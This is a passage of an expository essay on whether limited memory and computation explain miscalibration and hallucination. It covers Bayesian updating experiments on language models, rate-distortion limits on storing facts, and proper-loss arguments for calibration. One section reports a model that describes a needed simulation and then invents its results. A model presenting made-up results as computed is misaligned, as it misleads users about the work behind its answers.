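The predicted error depends on the kind of cost, so assuming that thinking is costly is not enough to predict conservatism. *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* applies two other costs to estimating a coin's bias from its flips. With a cost on precision, the reasoner overestimates small probabilities on average and has a limited memory of past flips. With a cost on unpredictability, the reasoner underestimates small probabilities.

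A larger change of mind doesn't obviously take more computation either. A calculator works out 89% as quickly as 73%. It is also odd that a person who needs the posterior to find the best compromise doesn't simply report the posterior. Zhu and colleagues would reply that she runs an approximate procedure and never solves the minimization problem. The procedure starts at the prior and gets closer to the posterior with each step, and the formula describes where she stops. They expect many procedures to behave like this, and the longer version, *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* (2025), finds the theory's predictions consistent with several models of the process.

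This is a good defence for procedures that start at the prior, such as the random walk that explains anchoring, but it fails for others. The driver who draws one sample also has very little computation, yet she reports 100%. Whether scarce computation leaves beliefs too close to the prior or makes them too extreme depends on what the procedure does before it stops.

It is also puzzling that people don't correct a bias they could know about. Someone who always uses an exponent of 0.47 could multiply each change in her log odds by 2.13 before reporting it, which would turn 73% back into 89%. In the theory, this correction also takes computation because it moves her further from the prior, but that explanation seems weak because one multiplication takes hardly any work.

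More plausibly, she doesn't know her exponent, which varies with the strength of the evidence. A factor that was right for three chips might overshoot for one, and she would need feedback on many past reports to learn the pattern. She may also have no reason to bother if nobody rewards her for accurate reports. Where the bias is stable and feedback is plentiful, a simple recalibration would do better with almost no extra effort, and conservatism would fail the fourth mark.

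### Language models with and without reasoning

A language model that must answer immediately has a fixed amount of computation, while one that can reason in text first has more. If the rule held for language models, those that answer immediately should stay too close to the prior, those that reason first should get closer to the Bayesian posterior, and neither should update too far.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested models on two guessing games. In 20 Questions, the model tries to identify one of 40 animals through yes-or-no questions. No outside source gives the exact likelihood of each answer for each animal, so the researchers calculated the Bayesian result from the model's own judgements of those likelihoods, which tests whether the model is consistent with itself.

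In their second game, ProteinWorld, the researchers invent eight proteins and six experiments, and the prompt gives the prior and all the relevant probability distributions. The model chooses an experiment, receives the result and reports a credence for each protein. A Bayesian program plays the same game to provide an external standard.

Before using these reports, Filbry and colleagues checked whether they could form a probability distribution by looking for Dutch books in three models' answers about 30 sets of related future events. When they asked about each event in a separate chat, more than half of the sets usually allowed a Dutch book. Within a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. This was good enough to proceed, since the games also take place in a single chat.

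Without reasoning, all five models tested did badly at both games. By the end, each gave the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than the Bayesian program did. Three of the models have a reasoning mode, which brought their errors close to zero in the simpler version of ProteinWorld, however many experiments they had run. Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program throughout. With reasoning, its credences in 20 Questions stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

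In one example, four proteins started out equally probable. After one experiment, the Bayesian credences were 97% for the first, 3% for the second and practically zero for the other two. Gemma 4 31B gave 64%, 36%, zero and zero without reasoning, but got all four right when it reasoned.

No single value of λ, the exponent on the likelihood, can reproduce the model's credences, although the 64% looks like conservatism. The model was far too cautious in comparing the first two proteins, where its credences correspond to a λ of about 0.17. That value would have left one of the other two proteins with a credence of about 3%, but the model showed no caution there and ruled it out completely.

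In the harder version of ProteinWorld, no formula gives the answer, so the usual approach is to simulate many random cases. The table shows what Gemini 2.5 Pro did with one such problem, in which each of the four proteins had a prior of 25%.

| Protein | Bayes | Reasoning only | Reasoning, no simulation allowed | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
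| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |

When the model could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and came very close to the right answer. Without code, it described the simulation it needed but made up the results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it used rough shortcuts and wrongly ruled out two proteins.

This is a serious problem for the theory. A reasoner who can't do the computation should stay near the prior, and here 25% for each protein would have been an excellent answer. Instead, the model moved far from the prior, and in the first attempt it shifted probability away from the most likely protein. Not every reasoning model makes up a simulation, though. Gemma 4 31B recognized that it had no code to run and went straight to a rough calculation.

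The models also did not stop reasoning at a sensible point. On the easier problems, they typically kept checking a correct answer for thousands of tokens, whereas a program that weighed computation against accuracy would have stopped.

### Too little weight and too much

Models also make both kinds of error in other tasks. In the study of belief updates mentioned earlier, every model tested changed its beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven models 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time, and recorded the probability each model gave to heads on the next flip. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%. The larger ones were better at distinguishing coins with different biases, but often went too far towards 0% or 100%.

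If the errors came from a penalty on computation that shrinks as models grow, models should update too little, and larger ones should come closer to the Bayesian answer without overshooting it. The small models fit this prediction, but the large ones don't.

Overreaction is even clearer with real scientific evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models biological hypotheses, such as that a certain drug lowers a certain gene's activity in one kind of cancer cell. They then showed the models up to 16 related experimental results, and the models stated a probability after each. Evidence like this has no agreed likelihood, so they compared changes in the stated odds with changes in how often the hypotheses turned out to be true.

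A slope summarizes the comparison. A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size on average, and a lower slope means they are too large. Every model had a slope below 1. For Qwen3-30B answering without reasoning, it was 0.13, so when the model's stated odds rose tenfold, the real odds rose by a factor of only about 1.3. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better but still updated too much. Part of this may be noise, because a model whose answers fluctuate at random will also seem to update too much.

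Training largely removed the overreaction. Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B with the Brier score as its penalty, and the slope rose from 0.13 to 0.89, with an interval that includes 1. The trained model still answered without reasoning, so it used the same network and about the same computation per answer. Since the network could update much better within those limits, the original overreaction was not a rational response to limited computation. Earlier training may not have rewarded updates of the right size.

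A model can forecast well overall and still update poorly. A version trained to output a number directly, without writing it in words, had the best Brier score, 0.177, but a slope of only 0.41.

### Old evidence and new

Zhu and colleagues' rule discounts evidence according to its strength, not how it is presented. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether presentation affects nine open models with between 8 and 397 billion parameters. They gave each model 64 coin flips, either written out in full or summarized as counts of heads and tails. Then they added 16 new flips and measured how far the model's estimate moved. They used this shift to calculate how many new flips the old evidence counted as, which should be 64 in both cases.

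The written-out flips were worth between 20 and 53, depending on the model and the wording of the question. The summary was worth between 9 and 151. Larger models were no closer to 64 on average.

The kind of conservatism in the urn example can't produce these numbers. A model that gave every flip an exponent of 0.47 would discount the old and new flips equally, so the old ones would still be worth 64. If it treated the old flips as a prior and discounted only the new ones, the old ones would be worth about 136. Two models did value the summary at 128 and 151, but they valued the same flips at 24 and 38 when the flips were written out.

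Li and colleagues suggest that the models re-read the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a count of the evidence behind a belief. On this view, the weight of a piece of evidence depends on how easily the model can extract it from the text. When three of the models reasoned in writing before answering, they wrote down the old counts and added the new ones. They then gave the 64 flips the weight of between 58 and 67 flips in either form. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong total.

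The same reliance on written working may explain why extra reasoning helps with some parts of a problem more than others. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a game with four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then has to identify the 90% button. Perfect play gets it right 68% of the time, and the 50 people in the study did so about 61% of the time.

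The researchers separated two sources of error: pressing uninformative buttons and drawing the wrong conclusion from the results. They measured the second by calculating how often a perfect reasoner would have named the right button from the same results. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the losses from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but the losses from poor button choices by only 3.0. With reasoning, the models drew better conclusions than people did on average, but chose less informative buttons.

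Guiomar and colleagues counted tokens in one model, gpt-oss-20b. It used more reasoning to choose buttons than to give the final answer, but its button choices improved less. The amount of reasoning therefore did not explain the difference, and a uniform penalty on computation would not predict which part of the task improves.

They also fitted a model of each player's memory. Many weak players gave too much weight to early results or to late ones, while extended reasoning brought the weights closer to equal. In one game, the evidence switched from favouring button C to favouring button A around the eleventh round. gpt-oss-20b stayed with C when it reasoned little and changed to A when it reasoned more. The fitted memory model suggests that it stayed with C because it gave the early results too much weight and the later ones too little, although the choice looks like conservatism.

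Extra computation usually brings these models closer to Bayesian updating, as a resource-rational account would predict. But the errors it removes include overreaction, forgetting and invented results as well as excessive caution. Limited computation can therefore help explain why a model's credence is wrong, but users can't infer from it whether the credence is too high or too low unless they know the model's updating procedure.

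## Storing facts in limited memory

More computation usually improves a model's response to evidence in the prompt, but reasoning for longer won't recover the ISBN in the first section's example if the network stored too little about it during training. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon set out in a 1959 paper, describes this memory limit mathematically.

### The least error for a given number of bits

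Suppose a student sees the answers to a true-or-false test in advance but can store only one bit for every three answers. A coin toss determined each answer. If she stores the first answer in each group of three and guesses the other two, she gets a third of all her answers wrong. She does better if she stores the majority answer and gives it for all three. Two of the eight possible patterns then produce no errors and the other six produce one, so she gets 25% wrong.

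Longer groups allow better schemes, down to a limit of 17%. The rate-distortion function R(D) describes this limit for every amount of memory. As *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, it is the smallest number of bits that a memory must retain, on average, to keep the expected error within D. For random true-or-false answers, where D is the share of wrong answers and at most 50%,

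R(D) = 1 − h(D), where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

The formula follows from a counting argument. A test with M questions has 2^M possible answer keys. If a share D of the answers may be wrong, one key can stand in for all the keys that differ from it in at most M × D places, and there are about 2^(M × h(D)) of these. The student therefore needs a set of about 2^(M × (1 − h(D))) keys, and M × (1 − h(D)) bits to record which one to use.

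| Bits per answer | Fewest errors possible | Errors from storing some answers exactly and guessing the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.92 | 1% | 4% |
| 0.71 | 5% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 11% | 25% |
| 0.19 | 25% | 41% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

The last few errors take the most memory to remove. Reducing the error rate from 1% to zero takes 0.08 bits per answer, and the same 0.08 bits would reduce the error rate of a student who knows nothing from 50% to 34%.

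Psychologists use the theory to work out how well human memory could perform at best. In *An Ideal Observer Analysis of Visual Working Memory*, Sims, Jacobs and Knill derived how an ideal memory of limited capacity would behave when recalling things seen a moment ago, which gives a standard for judging people's errors. Estimates of people's capacity for a simple feature such as colour or orientation are about 2 to 4 bits. If the feature's values follow a normal distribution, even an ideal memory with 3 bits has a typical error of one-eighth of their standard deviation, so an error of that size does not show that a memory is badly designed.

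Limited storage makes errors unavoidable in these examples, but it doesn't cause overconfidence. At half a bit per answer, the student is right 89% of the time and can report 89% confidence. The examples therefore don't explain why a language model would be confident about claims it has only partly stored.

### A few facts among many plausible claims

Guo and Li base their explanation on the fact that plausible false claims vastly outnumber true ones. They consider a universe of u claims, such as all 13-digit numbers. A random n of these are facts and the rest are false. Training shows the model which are which. Later the model receives one claim and returns a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a fact. The theory covers the sparse case, in which n is a tiny fraction of u.

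A perfect memory would accept all n facts and no false claims. For 10,000 facts among 10¹³ candidates, this takes about 31 bits per fact. Suppose the model has less memory and mistakenly accepts a share q of the false claims. Each state of its memory corresponds to a list of accepted claims containing about a share q of all candidates. The chance that any one list contains all n facts is qⁿ, so the model needs roughly 1/qⁿ different lists for one of them to fit. Recording which list fits takes n × log₂(1/q) bits, or log₂(1/q) per fact.

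This is the KL divergence from the ISBN example, which came to 3 bits when one fake in eight got through. Guo and Li prove a general version for scores of any kind:

minimum bits per fact = the smallest KL(scores on facts‖scores on non-facts) that the permitted errors allow

As facts become rarer, no method can use less memory than this, and the best method uses only slightly more. The theorem also covers Bloom filters, which programmers have used since 1970 to check whether an item is on a list. A Bloom filter accepts every item on the list and mistakenly accepts a small share of other items.

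### Why some false claims score as high as the facts

Guo and Li then work out the best scores when the penalty is log loss. The model's average loss on facts must stay below one limit and its average loss on non-facts below another. A single pattern of scores achieves this with the least memory:

- every fact gets the same high score, x*;
- a share q* of the non-facts also get x*;
- all the other non-facts get 0.

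With b bits per fact, q* = 2^(−b). Guo and Li refer to the false claims that get high scores as "hallucinations", the usual word for false statements that a model presents as true.

No false claim gets a score between 0 and the score that facts get. The memory a model needs depends on how often false claims get the scores that facts get. If no fact gets a certain score, any claim with that score must be false, so the model can lower its loss by giving that claim 0 instead, without needing more memory. The facts all share one score because each extra bit used for a fact reduces the loss by less than the bit before, so it is best to use the same number of bits for every fact.

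Forgetting some facts to store others better does much worse by this measure. Suppose a model has 10 bits per fact, and its loss gives facts and non-facts equal weight. If it spreads the bits evenly, its average log loss is about 0.004. If it forgets half of the facts and stores the rest almost perfectly, it can't distinguish the forgotten facts from non-facts and has to give both a score of about 1/3. Its average loss is then 0.48, more than a hundred times as high.

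### Ten thousand facts at 10 bits each

If the model uses 10 bits for each of 10,000 facts among 10¹³ candidate claims, it stores 100,000 bits in all. One in every 1,024 false claims then gets the same score as the facts, which amounts to about 10 billion false claims.

The weights in the loss determine how high the shared score is. If facts and non-facts have equal weight, the part of the loss that depends on the score x is proportional to

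−ln x − q* ln(1 − x)

This is lowest when 1/x = q*/(1 − x), which gives

x* = 1/(1 + q*)

For q* = 1/1,024, the score is 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%.

This score is perfectly calibrated on the mixture that the loss assumes, where half of the claims put to the model are facts. Of every 1,025 claims that score 99.9% there, 1,024 are true. But the whole universe contains 10,000 facts and 10 billion false claims with this score, so if someone draws claims at random from it, only about one in a million of those that score 99.9% is true.

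Both figures come from the same stored information. Ten bits per fact multiply the odds that a claim is true by 1,024, so the right credence depends on the prior odds.

| Share of the claims put to the model that are true | Correct credence at the shared score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 51% |
| One in a billion | One in a million |

The model can be calibrated in training and badly overconfident in use, even if what it has stored stays the same, because its confidence score becomes wrong when the proportion of true claims changes.

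### Why a threshold doesn't help

Accepting only claims that score above some threshold can't separate the facts from the 10 billion false claims, because they all have exactly the same score, 99.9%. Any threshold low enough to accept the facts also accepts every false claim.

A model could reduce false acceptances by storing something different from the start. For yes-or-no decisions, Guo and Li calculate the least memory that allows any given combination of missed facts and accepted falsehoods. At 10 bits per fact, the best possible combinations include these:

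| Facts accepted | Share of false claims accepted | Number of false claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,024 | 9.8 billion |
| 90% | 1 in 3,200 | 3.2 billion |
| 50% | 1 in 4.2 million | 2.4 million |

If the model forgot half of the facts, it could accept about 4,000 times fewer false claims, but it would still accept 2.4 million falsehoods along with 5,000 facts. Guo and Li show that the memory needed to eliminate false acceptances grows without limit as the universe of claims grows. In a universe of 10¹³ claims, the same 100,000 bits are enough to store about a third of the facts exactly and accept nothing else.

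Whether storing a third of the facts exactly would be a better use of the memory depends on the weights in the loss. With equal weights, a model that forgets most of the facts does very badly. But suppose claims were weighted by how often they occur in random draws from the universe, where one in a billion is true. The model that accepts 10 billion false claims would then assign both those claims and the facts a probability of one in a million, and its average loss would be practically the same as that of the model that stores a third of the facts exactly. Training therefore favours giving the facts and the accepted false claims the same high confidence only if it gives facts far more weight than they have in the universe, as any practical training set will.

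### Tests on small and larger models

To test whether real training produces this pattern, Guo and Li trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. They used networks with between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters and varied the weight on facts in the loss. When the facts' scores clustered near one high value, a visible group of false strings scored in the same region, as the theory predicts. With a low weight on facts, the scores of both groups spread out more.

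The KL divergence between the two sets of scores was about 12% above the minimum for the errors the networks made. This comparison measures how close the pattern of scores is to the best possible one, not how efficiently the parameters store information.

Weighting facts more heavily made the networks recognize more of them, but the networks also accepted false claims far more often and stored less information per fact. Guo and Li therefore advise developers to emphasize rejecting false claims in training.

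They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on 10,000 facts at a time. The facts were random 13-digit numbers in some runs and the real ISBNs from the first section in others. Across twelve runs, the divergence was 14–22% above the minimum. Results for random numbers and ISBNs fell in the same range, so whatever the model already knew about ISBNs did not noticeably improve the trade-off. Prior training did help the model reach a low loss much faster.

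These results support the theory's explanation of the shape of the errors. But the task matched the theory's assumptions unusually closely, since the models trained on clearly labelled facts and falsehoods. Base models rarely learn from text that contains a million labelled falsehoods for each fact.

### Wrong answers from lossy storage

Two theories from autumn 2026 take the idea further. The first replaces true-or-false judgements with questions. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, suppose that there are N possible questions, each with K possible answers, and that the right answers are random. A model sees M of the answers in training, stores B bits about them, and must answer every question. Its error rate is at least

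(M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

Here δ(r), the inverse of the rate-distortion function, is the lowest error rate possible with r bits per answer. The first term covers facts that the model saw but stored imperfectly, and the second covers facts it never saw and can only guess.

The table gives Wang and colleagues' figures for 160 bits of memory and 5,000 questions with ten possible answers each.

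| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Errors on seen facts | Errors on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |

As the model sees more facts, its overall error rate falls slightly, but its recall of the facts it has seen becomes much worse. This assumes that all the facts must share the memory equally. If the model could choose which facts to store, seeing more of them would never make it perform worse.

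Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern by fine-tuning several models on different numbers of invented facts. They also varied the size of the adapter, a small set of extra parameters that fine-tuning adjusts while the rest of the network stays fixed. As the number of facts grew, the error rate on facts from training rose towards the 90% expected from guessing, and larger adapters delayed the rise. The error rate on facts the models had never seen stayed near 90%. As facts were added, the models failed on rephrased questions sooner than on direct ones, so a model may have stored enough of a fact to answer one wording but not another.

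The theory predicts wrong answers but not overconfidence. With 0.32 bits per fact, the best possible memory gives the right answer about 35% of the time, and a model that reported 35% confidence would be calibrated. Guo and Li's high scores arise instead because their model evaluates claims from a mixture in which facts are common.

### Rules compete with facts for space

The second theory adds general rules. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes atomic facts, which a model can only memorize, from composite facts, which follow from atomic facts by a rule. For example, if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. A model that has learned the rule doesn't need to store the third fact separately.

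They split the information that a model retains from its training data into three parts:

total = information about the rules + memory of atomic facts + a record of which examples were in the training set

When total memory is fixed, a model that retains more about the rules has less room for atomic facts. Suppose it has 100,000 bits for 10,000 atomic facts and the rules that connect them. If the rules take 20,000 bits, 8 bits per fact remain. A model that still recognizes every fact must then accept at least one in 256 false claims, up from one in 1,024 if the rules took no memory.

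Xu and colleagues tested this by training small transformers from scratch on artificial facts, each written as three symbols for two entities and the relation between them. Rules of the same form as the grandmother rule linked the atomic facts to the composite ones. Each network learned the same number of atomic and composite facts, but the number of rules ranged from 16 to 6,400. They set the threshold just low enough to accept every true fact and counted the false ones that also passed. Networks trained with 6,400 rules generally accepted more false facts than networks of the same size with fewer rules. The difference shrank in larger networks, and networks with enough parameters accepted no false facts.

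The experiment supports the predicted direction but does not test the formula, because it did not measure how many bits went to the rules and how many to the facts. It also suggests that teaching a small model to reason better could make it less reliable on arbitrary facts.

### Facts that the model never saw

In an older and better-known argument, hallucination results from missing data, so the argument would apply even to a model with unlimited memory. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider a base model that generates statements without a prompt. Their example is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. Nobody who hadn't seen the post could work out whether such a statement is true.

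Suppose that a model trains on many posts like this, and half of them report something that appears nowhere else in the data. By an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953, about half of all future posts will then report something new as well. A model that matches the statistics of real posts must also produce statements outside its training data about half of the time. It has no way to tell which of these are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of its new statements will be false. With high probability,

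hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small terms

The small terms are negligible when the training set is large and false statements far outnumber facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 follow-up, extends the seen-once estimate to models that may decline to answer.

Calibration here concerns how often a model generates statements, not how confident it is in them. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in real text. Xu and colleagues point out that under the ordinary definition, a model that gave every fact a score of 1 and every falsehood a score of 0 would be perfectly calibrated and make no errors. The title of Kalai and Vempala's paper therefore doesn't imply that a model with well-calibrated credences has to say false things. Such a model could generate a new statement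 and, if asked, correctly give it a credence near zero.

Poor calibration alone does not prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that hallucination depends on the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model must produce some new statements to hallucinate, and if it does produce them, it will almost certainly hallucinate. A model could avoid hallucinating by repeating only what it has read, but it would then be poorly calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense and of little use for writing anything new.

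The two explanations apply to different facts. References to published papers usually appear many times in training data, on authors' web pages and in other papers' bibliographies. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical need for a model to invent them, and they name limited capacity as one possible reason why models do. Guo and Li model this case by assuming that the model has seen every fact and makes errors only for lack of memory. More training data could help with facts that a model has not seen, but for facts that it has stored badly, it would need more memory or access to an outside source. An outside source also helps with facts it has not seen.

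### How far the assumptions hold

Guo and Li assume that facts are random, but most real knowledge has some structure. Someone who knows that a person was born in Osaka can guess her nationality and first language. Wang and colleagues found that when several questions depended on one underlying fact, models could handle more questions before their recall failed. Guo and Li's theory therefore fits phone numbers and catalogue entries much better than it fits general knowledge.

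Real facts also differ in how often they matter. A model that encounters one fact a million times and another four times should use more bits to store the first, so different facts should end up with different error rates. Guo and Li cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 invented personal profiles. For people who appeared only four times in the training data, the largest model, with about 253 million parameters, was right about 40% of the time. A model with 7.2 million parameters got almost all of them wrong, and it wrote fluent, false profiles instead of leaving anything out.

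The closed-world assumption treats every claim outside the training data as false, which makes the task easier than it really is. For example, the ISBN of a book published after training ends would count as a fake. In their theory of rules and facts, Xu and colleagues allow claims outside the training data to be true, and they still find a minimum rate of false acceptances for atomic facts. Real models probably make both kinds of error, and a wrong answer alone isn't enough to tell which kind it is.

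The memory budget is harder to determine. In the theory, it is the amount of information the trained network holds about a particular set of facts, which can't be inferred from the number of parameters. Guo and Li's small transformers stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the larger adapters for Qwen3.5-2B, with 208,896 parameters, would have held about 42 bits for each of the 10,000 facts, more than enough to store them all exactly. But in one ISBN run, the adapter held only about 3.4 bits per fact. Even an optimal memory of that size would give about one fake in eleven the same score as the real ISBNs.

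Grammar and reasoning compete with facts for a model's memory, and Guo and Li suggest that common training methods also discourage pure memorization. Even knowing both effects, nobody can work out from a commercial model's size how many bits it devotes to ISBNs, so the theory can't predict its error rate.

Guo and Li infer the bits per fact from the same scores that the limit is supposed to explain, which weakens the case for calling such hallucinations resource-rational. Researchers can at least vary the capacity, and errors became rarer as it grew in experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues. The pattern of scores was also close to the prediction.

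A model could correct its credence at the shared score with almost no memory or computation, but only if it knew how rare true claims are among the questions people ask it. If only one claim in a thousand is true, the right credence at that score is 51%, and the model could get there from 99.9% by multiplying the odds once.

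## Why a limited model can still be calibrated

Many cases of miscalibration have a fix as simple as multiplying the odds once, which is the basis of the main argument against rational miscalibration. The argument has three premises:

1. Training minimizes a proper loss, that is, a proper scoring rule that serves as the penalty in training.
2. If a model is miscalibrated, a simple remapping of its confidence, such as 60% in place of 70%, would lower that loss.
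3. The remapping is easy to learn.

If all three are true, training should leave a model calibrated, however small it is. A shortage of memory or computation should instead reduce the model's resolution. A model that has stored few facts can't separate true claims from false ones very well, but it can still learn how often it is right.

### What a remapping can save

The second premise is a theorem. Suppose 60% of the claims to which a model assigns 70% confidence are true. Its average Brier score on those claims is 0.25, and changing the 70% to 60% would reduce it to 0.24. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that for any strictly proper loss, such as the Brier score, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no remapping of its confidence would lower its expected loss. Researchers call this condition local loss optimality.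 A model that meets it could still improve a great deal by learning more.

For models that are only roughly calibrated, Błasiok and colleagues consider smooth remappings, which change similar confidence levels by similar amounts. Under the Brier score,

(calibration error)² ≤ saving from the best smooth remapping ≤ 2 × calibration error

The calibration error here is roughly the average gap between confidence and frequency, with neighbouring confidence levels pooled. In the example, the gap is 0.1 and correcting it reduces the loss by 0.01, the minimum for a gap of that size. Correcting a gap of one percentage point might reduce the loss by only 0.0001.

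### What a correction is worth

Since remapping a model's predictions can lower its Brier score by so little, a resource-rational model might reasonably forgo it. Błasiok and colleagues calculate how much miscalibration this would allow. Suppose that training minimizes the Brier score plus λ for each unit of the model's complexity, and that a remapping adds at most one unit, such as one more layer. If a remapping could lower the Brier score by more than λ, the model would already include it. Any remaining improvement is therefore at most λ, and the calibration error is at most √λ, which is one percentage point when λ is 0.0001 and ten when λ is 0.01.

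Miscalibration can therefore be rational, but only when correcting it would gain no more than the resources needed for one remapping are worth. The value of those resources doesn't depend on how hard the questions are or how little the model knows about them. The correction for forecaster B in the first section was worth 0.04, so B could rationally omit it only if the resources for a remapping were worth at least that much.

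This limit applies only to models that can represent the remapping. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, often can't, because it converts a weighted sum of measurements into a probability using a fixed S-shaped curve. In an example from Błasiok and colleagues, half of the cases are negative, with a measurement x anywhere between −3 and 1, and half are positive, with x anywhere between −1 and 3. The correct probability of a positive case is therefore 0% when x is below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1.

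No S-shaped curve can match these three steps. The best one gives about 75% when x is 0.76, where the true frequency is 50%, and about 90% when x is 1.5, where the true frequency is 100%.

| Predictor | Log loss (nats) | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.69 | Yes |
| Best S-shaped curve | 0.42 | No |
| The three steps | 0.35 | Yes |

Logistic regression could be perfectly calibrated by always predicting 50%, but its loss would be much higher. It reaches its lowest loss by giving up calibration for resolution, the reverse of what the argument predicts. The argument therefore applies only to models flexible enough to adjust their own confidence. Deep neural networks usually are, because a few extra layers can compute a smooth remapping of confidence.

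### Which loss training minimizes

Even a flexible network may be calibrated only on its training data. Many image classifiers from around 2017 were badly calibrated on new images, although they were trained with a proper loss. They had trained on small datasets until they fit every example, and near-certainty was correct on those examples. Their developers cared mainly about the error rate on new images and often kept training after the log loss on new images had started to rise.

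*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of language models watch the loss on new text closely and stop training before it rises. The training data is also so large that a lower loss on it nearly always means a lower loss on new text. The first premise therefore describes base models well, at least for questions like those in their training data. It doesn't cover questions from a different mixture, and such questions were the problem with the score that facts share with some false claims.

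### Foreseeing the answer

The third premise is harder to establish for language models. A model might answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The answer's probability is split among these wordings, and the network never outputs the total. Nakkiran and colleagues estimate the total by sampling many answers and grouping them by meaning. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's sampled confidence. If this confidence is calibrated, the most common answer is right for 70% of the questions on which the confidence is 70%.

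This kind of calibration, too, is provably equivalent to local loss optimality. But here a remapping has to change the probability of every wording of the most common answer. Because the model writes one token at a time, it has to start making this correction before it has written the answer.

Suppose that the model's sampled confidence is 70% and should be 60%. The odds have to fall from 7:3 to 3:2, so every wording of the most common answer needs its weight multiplied by 9/14. For each possible next token, this works out as

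new weight = old probability × (1 − (5/14) × g)

where g is the chance that the model will end up giving that answer if it continues with this token. Say that half of its answers start with "The", of which 90% lead to the most common answer, and half start with "It's", of which 50% do. The new weights are 0.34 and 0.41, so the model should start with "The" 45% of the time. If it makes the same kind of adjustment at every later token, its sampled confidence will be exactly 60%.

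The arithmetic is easy, but the model needs to know g at every step and to know at the start that its confidence is 70%. This requires knowing what it is likely to say, not which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make the correction if it has this information. They assume, without proof, that training will find the circuit, because a base model should have no easy improvements left by the end of training.

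The theory makes three predictions. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated, because they can usually predict their own answers. Post-training can break this calibration if it uses rewards that are not proper losses. Step-by-step reasoning can also break it, because a model that has to work out an answer can't predict that answer beforehand.

### Base models, post-trained models and reasoning

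Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The four datasets were GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (difficult factual questions). Five examples in each prompt showed the model whether to answer in a few words, in a sentence or, for mathematics, with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question.

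| Model and style of answer | Sampled confidence |
|---|---|
| Base, direct answer | Calibrated in nearly all tests |
| Post-trained, direct answer | Often too high |
| Base, step by step | Too low |
| Post-trained, step by step | Too low on grade-school problems, too high on competition problems |

For base models that answered directly, calibration error did not depend noticeably on size or accuracy. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. This is the best evidence for the main argument, because the small models got many more questions wrong and their sampled confidence was correspondingly lower.

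The results for post-trained models suggest that their training objective makes them overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers with log loss, and a version that had also learned from preferences between pairs of answers. The first two were fairly well calibrated and the third was much worse. All three have the same architecture and parameter count, so a lack of memory or computation can't explain the difference. By contrast, Igoe and colleagues found that training with the Brier score largely removed a model's overreaction to evidence.

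Base models that reason step by step are underconfident for a different reason. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 samples disagreed with it. If each attempt at a problem is right 70% of the time and mistakes are independent, the most common of 50 answers will be right more than 99% of the time, but sampled confidence will be about 70%. The same models were calibrated when they answered the same kinds of problems directly, so the mathematics doesn't explain the underconfidence.

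Here a limit on computation does seem to cause miscalibration. To adjust its confidence from the first token, the model would have to predict the result of reasoning it hasn't done yet. But someone with the 50 answers and a record of past results could easily learn that when 70% of the answers agree, the shared answer is almost certainly correct.

### Predicting calibration without the right answers

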